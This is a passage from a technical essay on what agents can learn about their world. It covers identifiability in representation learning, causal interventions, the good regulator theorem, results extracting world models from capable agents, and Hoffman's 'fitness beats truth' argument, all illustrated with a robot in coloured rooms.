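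After the first glance, the ε-transducer has two states in colouring B and six in colouring A. Four of the six correspond to knowing which room the robot is in. Of the other two, one corresponds to knowing only that it is in room 2, 3 or 4, and the other to knowing only that it is in room 3 or 4. So the smallest model an agent can run may have more states than the world itself, because it has to include states of partial knowledge. A world with finitely many hidden states can even have an ε-transducer with infinitely many, which is where fractals like the one in the Mess3 experiment come from.

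Rosas and colleagues call a world model predictive if its state carries no information about future outcomes beyond what the history provides. They prove that merging the bisimilar states of any predictive model gives the ε-transducer, which is unique except for the names of its states. Suppose two robots share the interface of colouring B. One believes it lives in a ring of four rooms, and the other believes it lives in an endless corridor. Their beliefs may take very different amounts of memory, but if each robot merges the beliefs that lead to the same predictions, both will end up with the same states. No observation can settle their disagreement about how many rooms exist, because they always make the same predictions about which colour comes next.

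The engineer therefore has to choose between efficiency and interpretability. Quasi-probabilities give the smallest model, but its states are opaque. The ε-transducer shows what an agent could learn through its interface, but may be much larger. An engineer who wants to trace a bad outcome back to its causes needs a model that can run in reverse, and some world models cannot. For example, if each outcome repeats the agent's previous action, then in reverse each outcome would come before the action that determines it. This breaks the rule that later inputs cannot affect earlier outputs.

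### The brain in a vat

The paper's title refers to a well-known thought experiment. A computer reads the signals that a brain in a vat sends to its missing muscles, and feeds the brain the sensory signals that an ordinary world would have produced in response. In terms of interfaces, the vat and the ordinary world are two world models that generate the same probabilities. If so, no observation can ever favour one over the other, and greater intelligence won't help the brain find out which one it is in.

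That conclusion holds only if the computer gives the right probabilities for every sequence of actions, including experiments that the brain designs to detect the simulation. A simulation that saved computation by approximating those probabilities would have a different interface, and a brain that tried the right experiment could notice the difference. The mathematics doesn't show that anyone could build an exact simulation.

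This also doesn't mean that the two possibilities are equally likely, since the brain may have had good reason from the start to think one of them more probable. What the brain's internal states are about is a separate question. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a brain that had always been in a vat could not even think that it was in one.

### The choice of variables

In colouring B, the observations lack information about the world state. A different problem arises even when the observations contain all of that information. Suppose an agent sees pictures of a ball whose size and brightness vary, and each picture shows both exactly. The agent could represent each picture by two numbers, one for size and one for brightness. It could also use two numbers that each mix size with brightness, without losing any information. The question is whether the agent can tell from the pictures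 alone which pair matches the factors that vary independently in the world.

Researchers call a set of hidden factors identifiable if the observations determine it, apart from specified ambiguities. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes the usual target as recovering the factors except for their order and the scale of each one. For example, it is harmless if brightness comes out as the first variable or the second, or on a stretched scale, as long as it isn't mixed with size. A weaker target is to recover groups of factors, allowing mixing within each group.

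Even the weaker target can be out of reach. Let z₁ be the ball's size and z₂ its brightness, both measured from their averages in standard units. Suppose that they are independent and that each follows a bell curve with variance 1. Their joint probability density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the centre, so a plot of many balls is a round cloud of points that looks the same from every direction. Now rotate the axes by 45° and reverse one of them:

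u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  and  u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. They also follow bell curves, so they are independent, just like size and brightness. A world in which u₁ and u₂ are the real factors would produce the same pictures just as often. But changing u₁ alone changes both the ball's size and its brightness.

When the observations are linear mixtures of the factors, this problem is specific to bell curves, which are among the few perfectly round distributions, and factors that don't follow bell curves are identifiable. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independent factors are in general not identifiable from nonlinear mixtures. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result: for any two or more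 independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many other sets of variables have the same distribution, with every variable depending on every factor. Such a set can be constructed by stretching each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotating, and then undoing the stretching.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of images, using six methods meant to separate the factors. Random starting values and tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some networks separated the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify them without labels for the true factors.

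### What makes the factors identifiable

These negative results apply to an agent that receives separate pictures and knows nothing else. *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026) lists the kinds of extra information that researchers have used to learn more, including auxiliary variables, changes over time, interventions and several views of the same scene. Each gives the true factors a property that mixtures of those factors lack.

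An auxiliary variable is something else the agent observes that affects the factors, such as the time of day. Suppose the ball's brightness varies less at night, with a variance of 0.25, while the variance of its size stays at 1. At night, u₁ and u₂ then have a covariance of (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375. An agent that assumes the real factors are independent at every hour can therefore reject u₁ and u₂ as the real factors.

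Changes over time can also reveal the rotation. If size has a correlation of 0.9 from one picture to the next and brightness a correlation of 0.5, then the mixed variable u₁ in one picture has a correlation of (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2 with u₂ in the next, whereas size in one picture is uncorrelated with brightness in the next. If both factors change at the same rate, this difference disappears and the rotation is again undetectable.

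Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) analyze the case of equal rates in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*. LeJEPA is a method for training a network on pairs of related observations, such as successive frames of a video. The network has to give similar outputs for both observations in a pair. To prevent it from giving the same output for everything, its outputs overall also have to follow a bell-curve distribution with the same spread in every direction. If the hidden factors follow independent bell curves and change at the same rate, the best possible network recovers all of them up to a rotation, perhaps with a reflection.

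The proof splits any output of the network into a linear function of the factors, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If the factors have a correlation of ρ from one observation to the next, so does the linear part, but the correlation is only ρ² for the quadratic part and ρ³ for the cubic part. For ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear part therefore makes the outputs for consecutive observations less similar, so the best network's outputs are linear functions of the factors.

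In one test, Klindt and colleagues twisted two factors into a spiral by rotating each point about the centre, by a larger angle for points further out. The twisted cloud has the same distribution as the original, so separate observations could not have revealed the twist. Training on pairs removed it. In the ball example, this method would rule out spirals but could not determine whether the factors were size and brightness or u₁ and u₂.

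The result also depends heavily on the factors following a bell curve. Klindt and colleagues prove that, for independent factors with random changes of this kind, no other distribution guarantees linear recovery. They then trained networks on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the joint angles followed bell curves, a linear formula relating the angles to the network's outputs accounted for up to 95% of the variation. When the images came from an arm carrying out a task, the overall figure never exceeded 50%.

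### Using actions and interventions

An agent also has its own actions to learn from. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, study hidden states that change according to

zₜ₊₁ = A zₜ + B aₜ + noise

where the matrix A describes how the state changes by itself and B describes the effect of an action. They prove that an agent trained to predict its next representation can recover the state, A and B, again up to a rotation. Two conditions have to hold. The true factors must be easier to predict than any nonlinear function of them, and the actions must vary even when the state is the same. A driver who always brakes at one bend, and always equally hard, gives a learner no way to separate the effect of the brakes from the effect of the bend. If the braking varies only slightly, a model can predict ordinary driving well and still be badly wrong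 about what would happen without braking.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that each observation fully determines the state, so their theorem doesn't apply to colouring B, where varied actions reveal nothing more about the robot's position.

Unlike observation alone, interventions can rule out the rotated description. If somebody dims the light on the ball, the ball's brightness falls and its size stays the same. In the rotated description, u₁ falls and u₂ rises. An agent that knows the intervention affected only one factor can reject u₁ and u₂. Without that knowledge, it could just as well conclude that u₁ and u₂ are the real factors and that the intervention changed both.

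Most theorems in causal representation learning, the field that studies these questions, rely on some assumption of this kind. The hidden variables can affect one another, so researchers also aim to recover their causal relations. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reports a 2023 result by Squires and colleagues that, for linear mixtures, one perfect intervention on each hidden variable is enough to recover the whole model and, in the worst case, necessary. An intervention is perfect, or "hard", if it cuts a variable off from its usual causes. The order and scale of the variables remain undetermined, and according to *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026), no better result is possible without further assumptions about the variables.

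"Soft" interventions, which only change how a variable responds to its causes, reveal less than hard ones. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) compares the two for linear mixtures where each intervention may affect several variables and the learner doesn't know which. The learner can still recover every variable up to order and scale from hard interventions, but with soft ones each variable may remain mixed with its direct and indirect causes.

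Recent work has relaxed some of these requirements:

- **Fewer interventions.** Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, show for linear mixtures that the number of interventions can grow with the logarithm of the number of variables, if each one affects several variables. The learner need not know which variables these are, and the guarantee covers finite amounts of data.
- **Less control over what changes.** *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) allows nonlinear mixtures and uses data from environments that differ in almost any way, provided that they differ enough. The causal relations are then identifiable, but a variable may remain mixed with some of its direct causes.
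- **No interventions at all.** *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proves that passive data from a single environment can be enough if the hidden variables take separate values, such as on and off, and each affects only some of the observations.

These results replace one assumption with another. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) makes the general point that changes between environments can identify a representation only if the model restricts what may change. Even then, *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which a learner identifies the variables but has no guarantee that its model correctly describes the effects of interventions.

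Real data have been harder than the theorems suggest. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested representative methods on an optical experiment whose true factors were known because they were its control settings. None of the methods recovered the factors consistently, and most failed even on a simplified simulation of the experiment.

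Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, examined three leading methods for training agents with internal world models, using simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. They could usually recover positions from the trained networks' internal states, with an error 0–7% as large as shuffled data would give. The error for velocities was 3–22%, and it was much larger for networks trained on images than for those given the physical state directly. The images did contain the information, since two successive positions are enough to calculate a velocity. A network can therefore represent a hidden variable poorly even when its training data are enough, in principle, to identify that variable.

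### Whether simplicity can decide

When two models generate the same observations, an agent could still prefer the simpler one. Scientists do this all the time, and it seems reasonable for a robot to do the same. The preference can take the form of a prior, meaning the probabilities that the agent assigns to the models before it observes anything. Bayes' rule then gives the odds between models M₁ and M₂ after a history h:

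P(M₁ | h) ÷ P(M₂ | h) = [P(h | M₁) ÷ P(h | M₂)] × [P(M₁) ÷ P(M₂)]

If the models have the same interface, the first ratio on the right is always 1, so the odds never change. A robot that initially assigns a ring of two rooms four times the probability of a ring of four will still do so after a million steps. In colouring B the ring has four rooms, so the robot will also be wrong to favour two.

Scientists usually choose between theories that make different predictions. A straight line and a wavy curve may both pass through ten measured points, but they predict different values for the eleventh. If someone chooses the line because it's simpler, the next measurement may prove them wrong. The past success of simple theories is evidence for choosing the simpler theory in cases like this. It is much weaker evidence for choosing the simpler of two models that predict the same result for every possible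 measurement, because nobody has ever been able to check such a choice by observation alone.

It can also be unclear which model is simpler. Rosas and colleagues note that the world model with the fewest states may differ from the one whose states have the least entropy, although the two coincide for predictive models. In the ball example, neither pair of variables is simpler in itself, because the same formulas that turn size and brightness into u₁ and u₂ also turn them back.

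Any difference in simplicity has to come from how the variables produce the pictures. Perhaps the rules for drawing a ball are shorter when they refer to size and brightness. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) develops an idea of this type. It restricts the function that turns factors into observations to exclude the standard counterexamples to identifiability. But this only helps if the real world satisfies the restriction. Locatello and colleagues likewise argue that every method in the field needs a bias that favours one solution, and data from a world where that solution is right. Klindt and colleagues defend their bell curves by arguing that these assume as little as possible and that sums of many small influences tend to follow them. They call these points "arguments rather than evidence", and add that observations alone can't reveal whether the real factors follow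 bell curves.

Evolution or an engineer may still have given an agent a prior that suits the worlds it usually encounters, in which case its choices between equivalent models will mostly be correct. The agent can't confirm this from its own observations, but an engineer who knows the true world states can. Small models also take less memory and are often easier to learn, which is a practical reason to prefer them but no reason to think they are true.

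Models that are equivalent today may also stop being equivalent when the agent gets a new sensor or learns a new action. Suppose an engineer fits the robot with a thermometer, and room 3 is colder than room 1. A robot that had settled on the two-room model couldn't explain the new readings, but one that had kept the four-room model as a possibility could explain them by assigning different temperatures to rooms 1 and 3.

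## Whether success at a task requires a model of the world

An agent's observations limit what it can learn about the world, but its success at a task may show that it has learned something. If a robot always finds its way to a particular room, we might conclude that it must contain a model of the building, whether or not its designers gave it one. Since 1970, researchers have proved several theorems supporting this kind of inference, which use different definitions of success and of a model.

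In colouring A, room 1 is red and the other three rooms are white. A robot that follows the rule "move until you see red, then stay" always ends up in room 1. It needs no floor plan, and its action depends only on the colour it sees now.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known theorem comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), a paper in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain must form models of its environment to be successful and efficient at keeping its owner alive.

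In their set-up, the world state S takes each of its values with a fixed probability. A regulator responds with an action A, and S and A together determine an outcome Z. The regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy H(Z), a measure of how much the outcome varies.

Suppose a robot starts in one of four rooms, each equally likely, and knows which one. It can then move up to three rooms clockwise, and the outcome is the room where it stops. It can reduce the entropy to zero by always stopping in the same room. To stop in room 1, it moves 0, 3, 2 or 1 rooms, depending on whether it starts in room 1, 2, 3 or 4. (Always stopping in room 3 would count as equally good regulation, because entropy doesn't depend on which outcome occurs.)

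The proof has two steps. First, an optimal regulator never chooses at random between actions that lead to different outcomes. If the robot tossed a coin in room 2 and stayed there on heads, it would stop in room 1 seven times in eight and in room 2 one time in eight. The entropy would be 0.54 bits, and the robot could reduce it to zero by always going to room 1. In general, shifting probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one lowers the entropy, so a regulator that can still do this is not optimal.

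Second, if several actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator can always use one of them without making the outcome less predictable. Its action is then a function of the world state, A = f(S), which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

The result is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby note that some optimal regulators are not models, but they call these regulators unnecessarily complex, meaning only that the regulators choose at random between actions with the same outcome. A function of the world state can also be extremely simple. Suppose our robot has a button that sends it to room 1 from anywhere. Always pressing the button is optimal, and it is a constant function of the starting room, so the robot counts as a model of the building even though it would do just as well without sensing which room it is in.

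The proof also assumes that the regulator has complete access to the world state, which agents that depend on sensors rarely have. A thermostat, for example, senses the temperature of a room but not the open window that is cooling it.

### Partial information and limited memory

John Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the theorem's original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He repaired the theorem in stages.

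The first repair gives the regulator a history h of observations instead of the world state. It also replaces low entropy with high expected utility, where U(s, a) measures how good action a is in state s. The best action is the one that maximises

Σₛ P(s | h) U(s, a)

Since only the belief state P(s | h) matters here, a regulator without needless variation will respond in the same way to any two histories that lead to the same belief state. It behaves as if it computed the belief state and then discarded the history.

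A robot needn't actually maintain belief states to fit a description that uses them. A robot following the rule "move until red" fits the description because seeing red and seeing white lead to different belief states, and the robot responds differently to each. Yet it could consist of a colour sensor wired to a switch.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends this result to regulators that minimise entropy. This is harder because the regulator can't treat each history separately. If two histories are equally likely, and the regulator always produces outcome 1 after one and outcome 2 after the other, the outcome is certain given the history, but the overall entropy is 1 bit.

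The proof considers one history and holds fixed what the regulator does after all others. After this history, the regulator takes one action with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of two distributions. Its entropy is a concave function of q, so it is lowest when q is 0 or 1. Choosing at random can therefore be optimal only if both actions lead to the same distribution of outcomes. The proof also allows chance to affect the outcome. Its conclusion is again about the regulator's behaviour, not its internal structure.

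To reach a conclusion about what is inside the regulator, Wentworth added a limited memory. The regulator observes a history h, stores a summary m(h) and loses access to h itself. Later it receives a request y, which sets the task, and it has to act on the summary and the request alone. The theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator always makes the best possible decision.
- Information arrives at two different times, and the regulator has to carry the earlier information forward.
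- Memory is costly, so the regulator stores no more than the best decisions require.
- The possible requests are varied enough. For any two histories with different belief states, the best responses to at least one request are different.

Suppose that two histories h and h′ lead to the same belief state. The best response to every request is then the same, so storing the difference between them would waste memory. Now suppose that they lead to different belief states. For at least one request the best responses differ, and since the response depends only on the memory and the request, the memory has to differ too. (To keep the argument simple, Wentworth assumes that there is only one best strategy.) It follows that

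m(h) = m(h′) if and only if P(s | h) = P(s | h′)

In other words, the memory is a belief state in some code or other.

For example, a robot in colouring A looks at its room, moves once and looks again. If it saw red then white, it is in room 2. If it saw white then red, it is in room 1. If it saw white twice, it is in room 3 or room 4, with equal probability. If it only ever receives the request "press the button if you are in room 1", it needs two memory states. If it may also receive the request "press the button if you are in room 2", it needs three, one for each belief state.

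The fourth condition is demanding. A regulator has to distinguish a belief of 0.6 from one of 0.7 only if some request has different best responses in the two cases, such as a bet worth taking at 0.7 but not at 0.6. The third condition matters because a regulator with plenty of memory could otherwise store its raw readings and look up the best response in a table when the request arrives, without computing a belief state.

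### Reading beliefs into an agent

These theorems all involve a single decision. Virgo and colleagues instead study an agent that keeps interacting with its environment, in a deterministic world. They consider pairs (m, s) of an internal state and a world state, and define three things:

- The **good set** G contains the pairs that count as acceptable. For a thermostat, these might be all the pairs in which the room is between 19 °C and 25 °C.
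- A **regulating set** R is a non-empty part of G that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if it has at least one regulating set.
- A **belief map** B assigns to each internal state m a set B(m) of world states, which we interpret as the states that the agent considers possible.

A belief map is consistent if its beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. Suppose an agent in internal state m takes its action, receives an observation and moves to internal state m′. A reasoner would update B(m) just as the robot updated its list of possible rooms. The new set B(m′) must include every state that is still possible after this update. It may also include others, because Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget.

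Every good regulator has a consistent belief map about its environment. To prove this, take a regulating set R and let B(m) be the set of all world states s for which the pair (m, s) is in R. Pick any s in B(m) and let the agent and the environment run for one step, to m′ and s′. Pairs in R stay in R, so (m′, s′) is in R too, and s′ is in B(m′) by definition. B(m′) therefore includes every state that the world could have reached from a state in B(m), which is what consistency requires. Because R lies inside G, we can also interpret the agent as always believing that its goal is being met.

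We can apply this to "move until red". The robot has two internal states, "search", in which it moves, and "park", in which it stays. It switches from search to park when it sees red. Suppose that its task is never to park outside room 1. Here are three regulating sets and the beliefs they produce:

| Colouring | Where the search may start | Belief in "search" | Belief in "park" |
|---|---|---|---|
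| A | any room | room 1, 2, 3 or 4 | room 1 |
| A | any white room | room 2, 3 or 4 | room 1 |
| B | room 3 or 4 | room 3 or 4 | room 1 |

The first two rows describe the same robot in the same building. They differ only in which starting positions we choose to include, and this choice makes the searching robot's belief more definite in the second row.

In the third row, which uses colouring B, the robot can never tell the two red rooms, 1 and 3, apart. But if it starts searching in room 3 or room 4, it parks in room 1, the next red room it enters. The theorem therefore lets us interpret the parked robot as certain that it is in room 1. Had it started in room 2, it would have parked in room 3 in the same internal state. The certainty comes from our assumption about where the robot started, so its internal state doesn't track the difference between the two rooms.

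Virgo and colleagues also apply their theorem to a doorstop, which counts as a good regulator because it keeps a door open. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its belief is always the whole regulating set. They call such a model trivial and don't recommend taking it seriously. At the other extreme is a detective, who rules out suspects as clues come in and whose internal states we can hardly describe without mentioning the case. Most agents fall in between, and Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

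For these reasons, they assign the model partly to the observer, who has to decide which part of the world is the agent, what its goal is and which regulating set to use. The observer can also choose what the beliefs are about. "Move until red" works equally well in a ring of a hundred rooms with one red room, so we could interpret the robot as having beliefs about that ring instead. But the choice isn't arbitrary, because whether a set of pairs is a regulating set depends on how the agent and its environment behave. The idea draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as having beliefs and goals to make sense of what it does.

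### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model more strictly, as an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which an agent could use to predict the results of its actions. They prove that one can calculate such an estimate from the choices of an agent that is good at enough different goals.

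The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent may fall short of the best possible performance by a proportion δ, which is its regret:

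P(agent achieves goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves goal)

This must hold for every goal up to depth n. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent achieves some goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

Suppose again that room 3 has a slippery floor, so that attempts to leave it succeed only nine times in ten. We don't know this, but we have a robot that can see its room number and is good at its goals. We ask it to try to leave room 3 ten times, and offer it two ways to succeed. It can stay put on its very first step and then get out at most r times, or it can move on its first step and then get out more than r times. Its first action is therefore a bet on how often it will get out:

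| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | move |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | move |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | stay |

An optimal robot switches from moving to staying when r goes from 8 to 9. From this switch alone, we can work out that the probability of leaving room 3 is between about 0.84 and 0.93. We never had to watch the robot in room 3. More attempts narrow the range, and Richens and colleagues prove a general bound on the error of the estimate P̂:

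|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a probability of 0.9 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.042 if the agent is perfect. If the agent achieves its goals only half as often as the best possible agent, the error is still at most 0.06. The guarantee is much less useful for rare events. At the same depth, even a perfect agent could have an error of up to 0.0045 for an event with probability 0.001, so it might treat the event as impossible.

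The theorem does not apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. To reach a particular state in one step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead there, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that the transition probabilities cannot be bounded from such an agent's choices.

They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

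The word "contain" in the paper's title means that the transition probabilities can be inferred from an agent's choices across all its goals. This doesn't show that the agent uses them to plan or stores them in any recognisable form. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem.

The theorem allows a capable agent to have an incomplete model of the world. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that are good at a limited range of tasks. Their choices reveal a partial model, which covers only the actions those tasks involve.

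### When the agent cannot see the world state

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state of the environment at every step, as if the robot in our example could read its room number. Their theorem shows that such a robot's choices encode how the rooms are connected. It does not address how a robot with only a colour sensor would work out which room it was in, a limitation that Richens and colleagues acknowledge.

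*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that receive only observations and may act at random. The regret δ must now be below ½, because otherwise an agent could choose its first action by tossing a coin and reveal nothing. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent.

This is because the goals still refer to the real states. In the slippery-room example, a robot that can't see anything can place its bet with its first action and then move at random. With no time limit, it will eventually make its ten attempts to leave room 3, even if it can't detect them. Only the bet requires knowledge. A blind robot that bets well must know the probability, but it can't have learned it from observations that never vary, so somebody must have built it in.

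Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the theorem false.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, instead defines the tasks by observations. The agent bets on the results of tests like those used in predictive state representations, such as whether it will see red after moving once. If the odds are 75 to 25, the wrong bet wins 25% of the time instead of 75%, which gives up two-thirds of the achievable success. An agent with low average regret can't make this mistake often. If its average regret is 2%, and half of the tests have odds at least this clear, it bets wrongly on at most 6% of that half.

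Betting well on the next colour therefore requires remembering more than the last one. Suppose one robot in colouring A has seen red and then white, and another has seen white three times, with a move between glances. The first is in room 2 and will certainly see white after its next move, while the second is in room 4 and will certainly see red. A robot that remembers only the last colour must bet the same way in both cases, so on average it wins half of these bets when it could have won them all. Nayebi proves more generally that merging two histories that require opposite confident bets always produces at least a certain amount of regret.

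Bets at even odds show only whether the agent considers a result more or less likely than not. Nayebi gives an example of two environments where the probabilities differ but the best bet is always the same. To recover the probabilities, we can offer the agent a choice between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05.

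The result is a model of future observations, not of the world states behind them. In colouring B, a robot could win every possible bet about colours without recording whether it was in room 1 or room 3. In the extension to tasks about observations, success therefore requires only the ability to predict observations. Success in the extension to tasks about world states requires knowledge of those states, which the agent's observations may not be able to provide.

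### Coping with a changed environment

In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved an earlier theorem about agents that have to keep making good decisions when somebody intervenes to change how parts of the environment work, rather than pursue new goals. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), if an agent's regret stays below δ across a whole family of such interventions, its choices reveal a causal model whose accuracy depends on δ. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that a 2025 paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan extends the result to sequences of decisions.

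A causal model contains more information than transition probabilities do. Suppose the temperature of a room and the reading on its thermometer both change within a single time step. The transition probabilities include how often each combination occurs, but not whether the temperature affects the reading or the reverse. An agent can pursue various goals in an undisturbed room without knowing this, but it needs to know if it has to keep the room comfortable when somebody may hold a match to the thermometer. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

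This theorem also does not show how the agent represents the causal model, or whether it does so at all. *Math for AI safety* raises the question of whose variables the extracted model uses. The version of the theorem it describes fixes the causal diagram in advance, so the variables come from the researcher. An agent that represented a ball by mixtures of size and brightness might behave the same way as one that kept the two separate.

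### Agents with no evident model

Many simple agents succeed at their tasks with nothing inside them that looks like a model. Virgo and colleagues mention two well-known sets of examples. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary vehicles with a few sensors wired directly to their motors. In one, a light sensor on each side drives the opposite wheel, so more light on the left makes the right wheel turn faster and the vehicle turns left, towards the light. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer used simulated evolution to produce agents with small neural networks that catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds.

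The theorems are compatible with the vehicle and with "move until red", but for different reasons:

- The original good regulator theorem counts any fixed response to the world state as a model. If we treat the light on the sensors as the world state, the vehicle's wiring qualifies, but this says very little about the vehicle.
- Wentworth's theorem about memory doesn't apply, because neither agent has to store information for later use or deal with a variety of requests.
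- Virgo and colleagues can attribute beliefs to any agent that counts as a good regulator, but the beliefs may be very simple. The robot's two internal states amount to "I could be anywhere" and "I am in room 1".
- The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires an agent that can take on many goals. A robot that can only look for red will fail if we ask it to go to room 3.

An agent with a single goal still has to suit its environment to some extent. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measured how much in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They consider an agent that sees the world state and maximises one reward, in an environment about which we initially know nothing. With four states and two actions, there are 2⁴ = 16 policies, or ways to assign an action to each state. By symmetry, each policy is the best one in a sixteenth of all possible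 environments, so learning which is best gives us 4 bits of information about the environment. For n states and m actions, it gives us n log₂ m bits. A full description of the four-state environment takes 24 separate probabilities, so the best policy for one goal reveals only a small part of it.

"Move until red" contains even less information. It assigns one of two actions to each of two colours, and only four such rules exist, so it can carry at most 2 bits. The robot did not have to learn the rule, because its designer knew that the target room was red and chose the rule accordingly, much as evolution can fit an animal's reflexes to its surroundings.

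In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representations, because the world is its own best model. An agent can act without them as long as its current observation contains everything its next action depends on. If the target is room 3 instead of room 1, the robot can't recognise it by colour alone, because rooms 2 and 4 are also white. It can still succeed by moving until it sees red and then moving twice more, but it has to keep count. That count tracks its position in the ring, even though the robot was not given a floor plan.

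Beer's agents are a less clear case than Braitenberg's vehicles. The agents move back and forth under a falling object before committing to catch or avoid it. If the final sensor readings don't distinguish a circle from a diamond, information from earlier readings has to persist somewhere. It could persist in the network's activity or in the agent's position relative to the object.

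## Whether selection for usefulness works against accuracy

"Move until red" works without a floor plan because the robot's task depends on a single distinction. Natural selection also favors success rather than knowledge, and some researchers conclude that it works against accurate perception. In *The Interface Theory of Perception*, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, the best known of these researchers, compares our perceptions to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be green, rectangular and in the middle of the screen, but the file itself is none of these things. The icon is useful because it lets people edit or delete the file without knowing about voltages and magnetic fields.

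Hoffman compares space and time, as our species perceives them, to a computer desktop, and physical objects to its icons. Dragging an icon to the trash can lose months of work, just as picking up a rattlesnake can be fatal. Hoffman argues that we can take both the icon and the snake seriously without believing that either shows us what is really there.

### When payoff rises and then falls

The strongest argument for this view starts from the difference between a quantity and what it is worth to an animal. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, illustrate it with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs die if the water is too salty or not salty enough. Suppose that salinity has 11 equally common levels, with these payoffs for laying eggs:

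0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2, 0

The frog has only two percepts, which we can call red and green. It compares two pools of different salinity and picks the one whose percept has the higher average payoff. If both pools look the same, it picks at random. How well it does depends on which levels look red and which look green:

| What the frog's percepts separate | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| nothing | 10.18 |
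| levels 1–5 from levels 6–11 | 10.67 |
| levels 1–3 from levels 4–11 | 12.04 |
| levels 4–8 from all the others | 13.89 |
| every level from every other | 14.87 |

Splitting the salt levels into a low half and a high half tells the frog the most about how salty a pool is, but barely helps it choose better than it would blindly. Both halves contain good and bad pools, so their average payoffs are close, at 9.2 and 11. If the frog instead groups levels 4 to 8 together, the average payoff is 17.6 for that group and 4 for the remaining levels. This frog can't tell very fresh water from very salty water, but it usually finds a good pool.

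Hoffman calls a percept veridical, or truthful, only if it preserves the structure of the world, which here means the order of the levels. The splits in the second and third rows preserve that order, because every level that looks red is lower than every level that looks green. Grouping levels 4 to 8 does not preserve it, and Hoffman calls such a mapping a strict interface strategy.

The frog in the last row does best, so accuracy itself does no harm. The conflict arises because two percepts can't distinguish all 11 levels. Hoffman therefore compares perceivers of equal complexity, meaning the same number of percepts. In simulated evolution with a single payoff function, the strict interface strategies consistently won.

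The conflict disappears if the payoff always rises with the quantity, because ranking levels by payoff then also ranks them by quantity. But payoffs that rise and then fall are common in biology. Too little or too much water can kill an animal, and its body has to keep salt, oxygen and much else within limits.

### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

Simulations cover only the cases that somebody runs, so Hoffman's group also looked for a general proof. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, compare two ways of using percepts to choose between territories. Both have the same perceptual map, which assigns a percept x to each world state w. They also have the same prior probabilities of world states and the same fitness function f(w), which gives the payoff of each state. They differ only in how they choose:

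- **Truth.** For each percept, the organism finds the most probable world state. It then picks the territory whose most probable state has the highest payoff.
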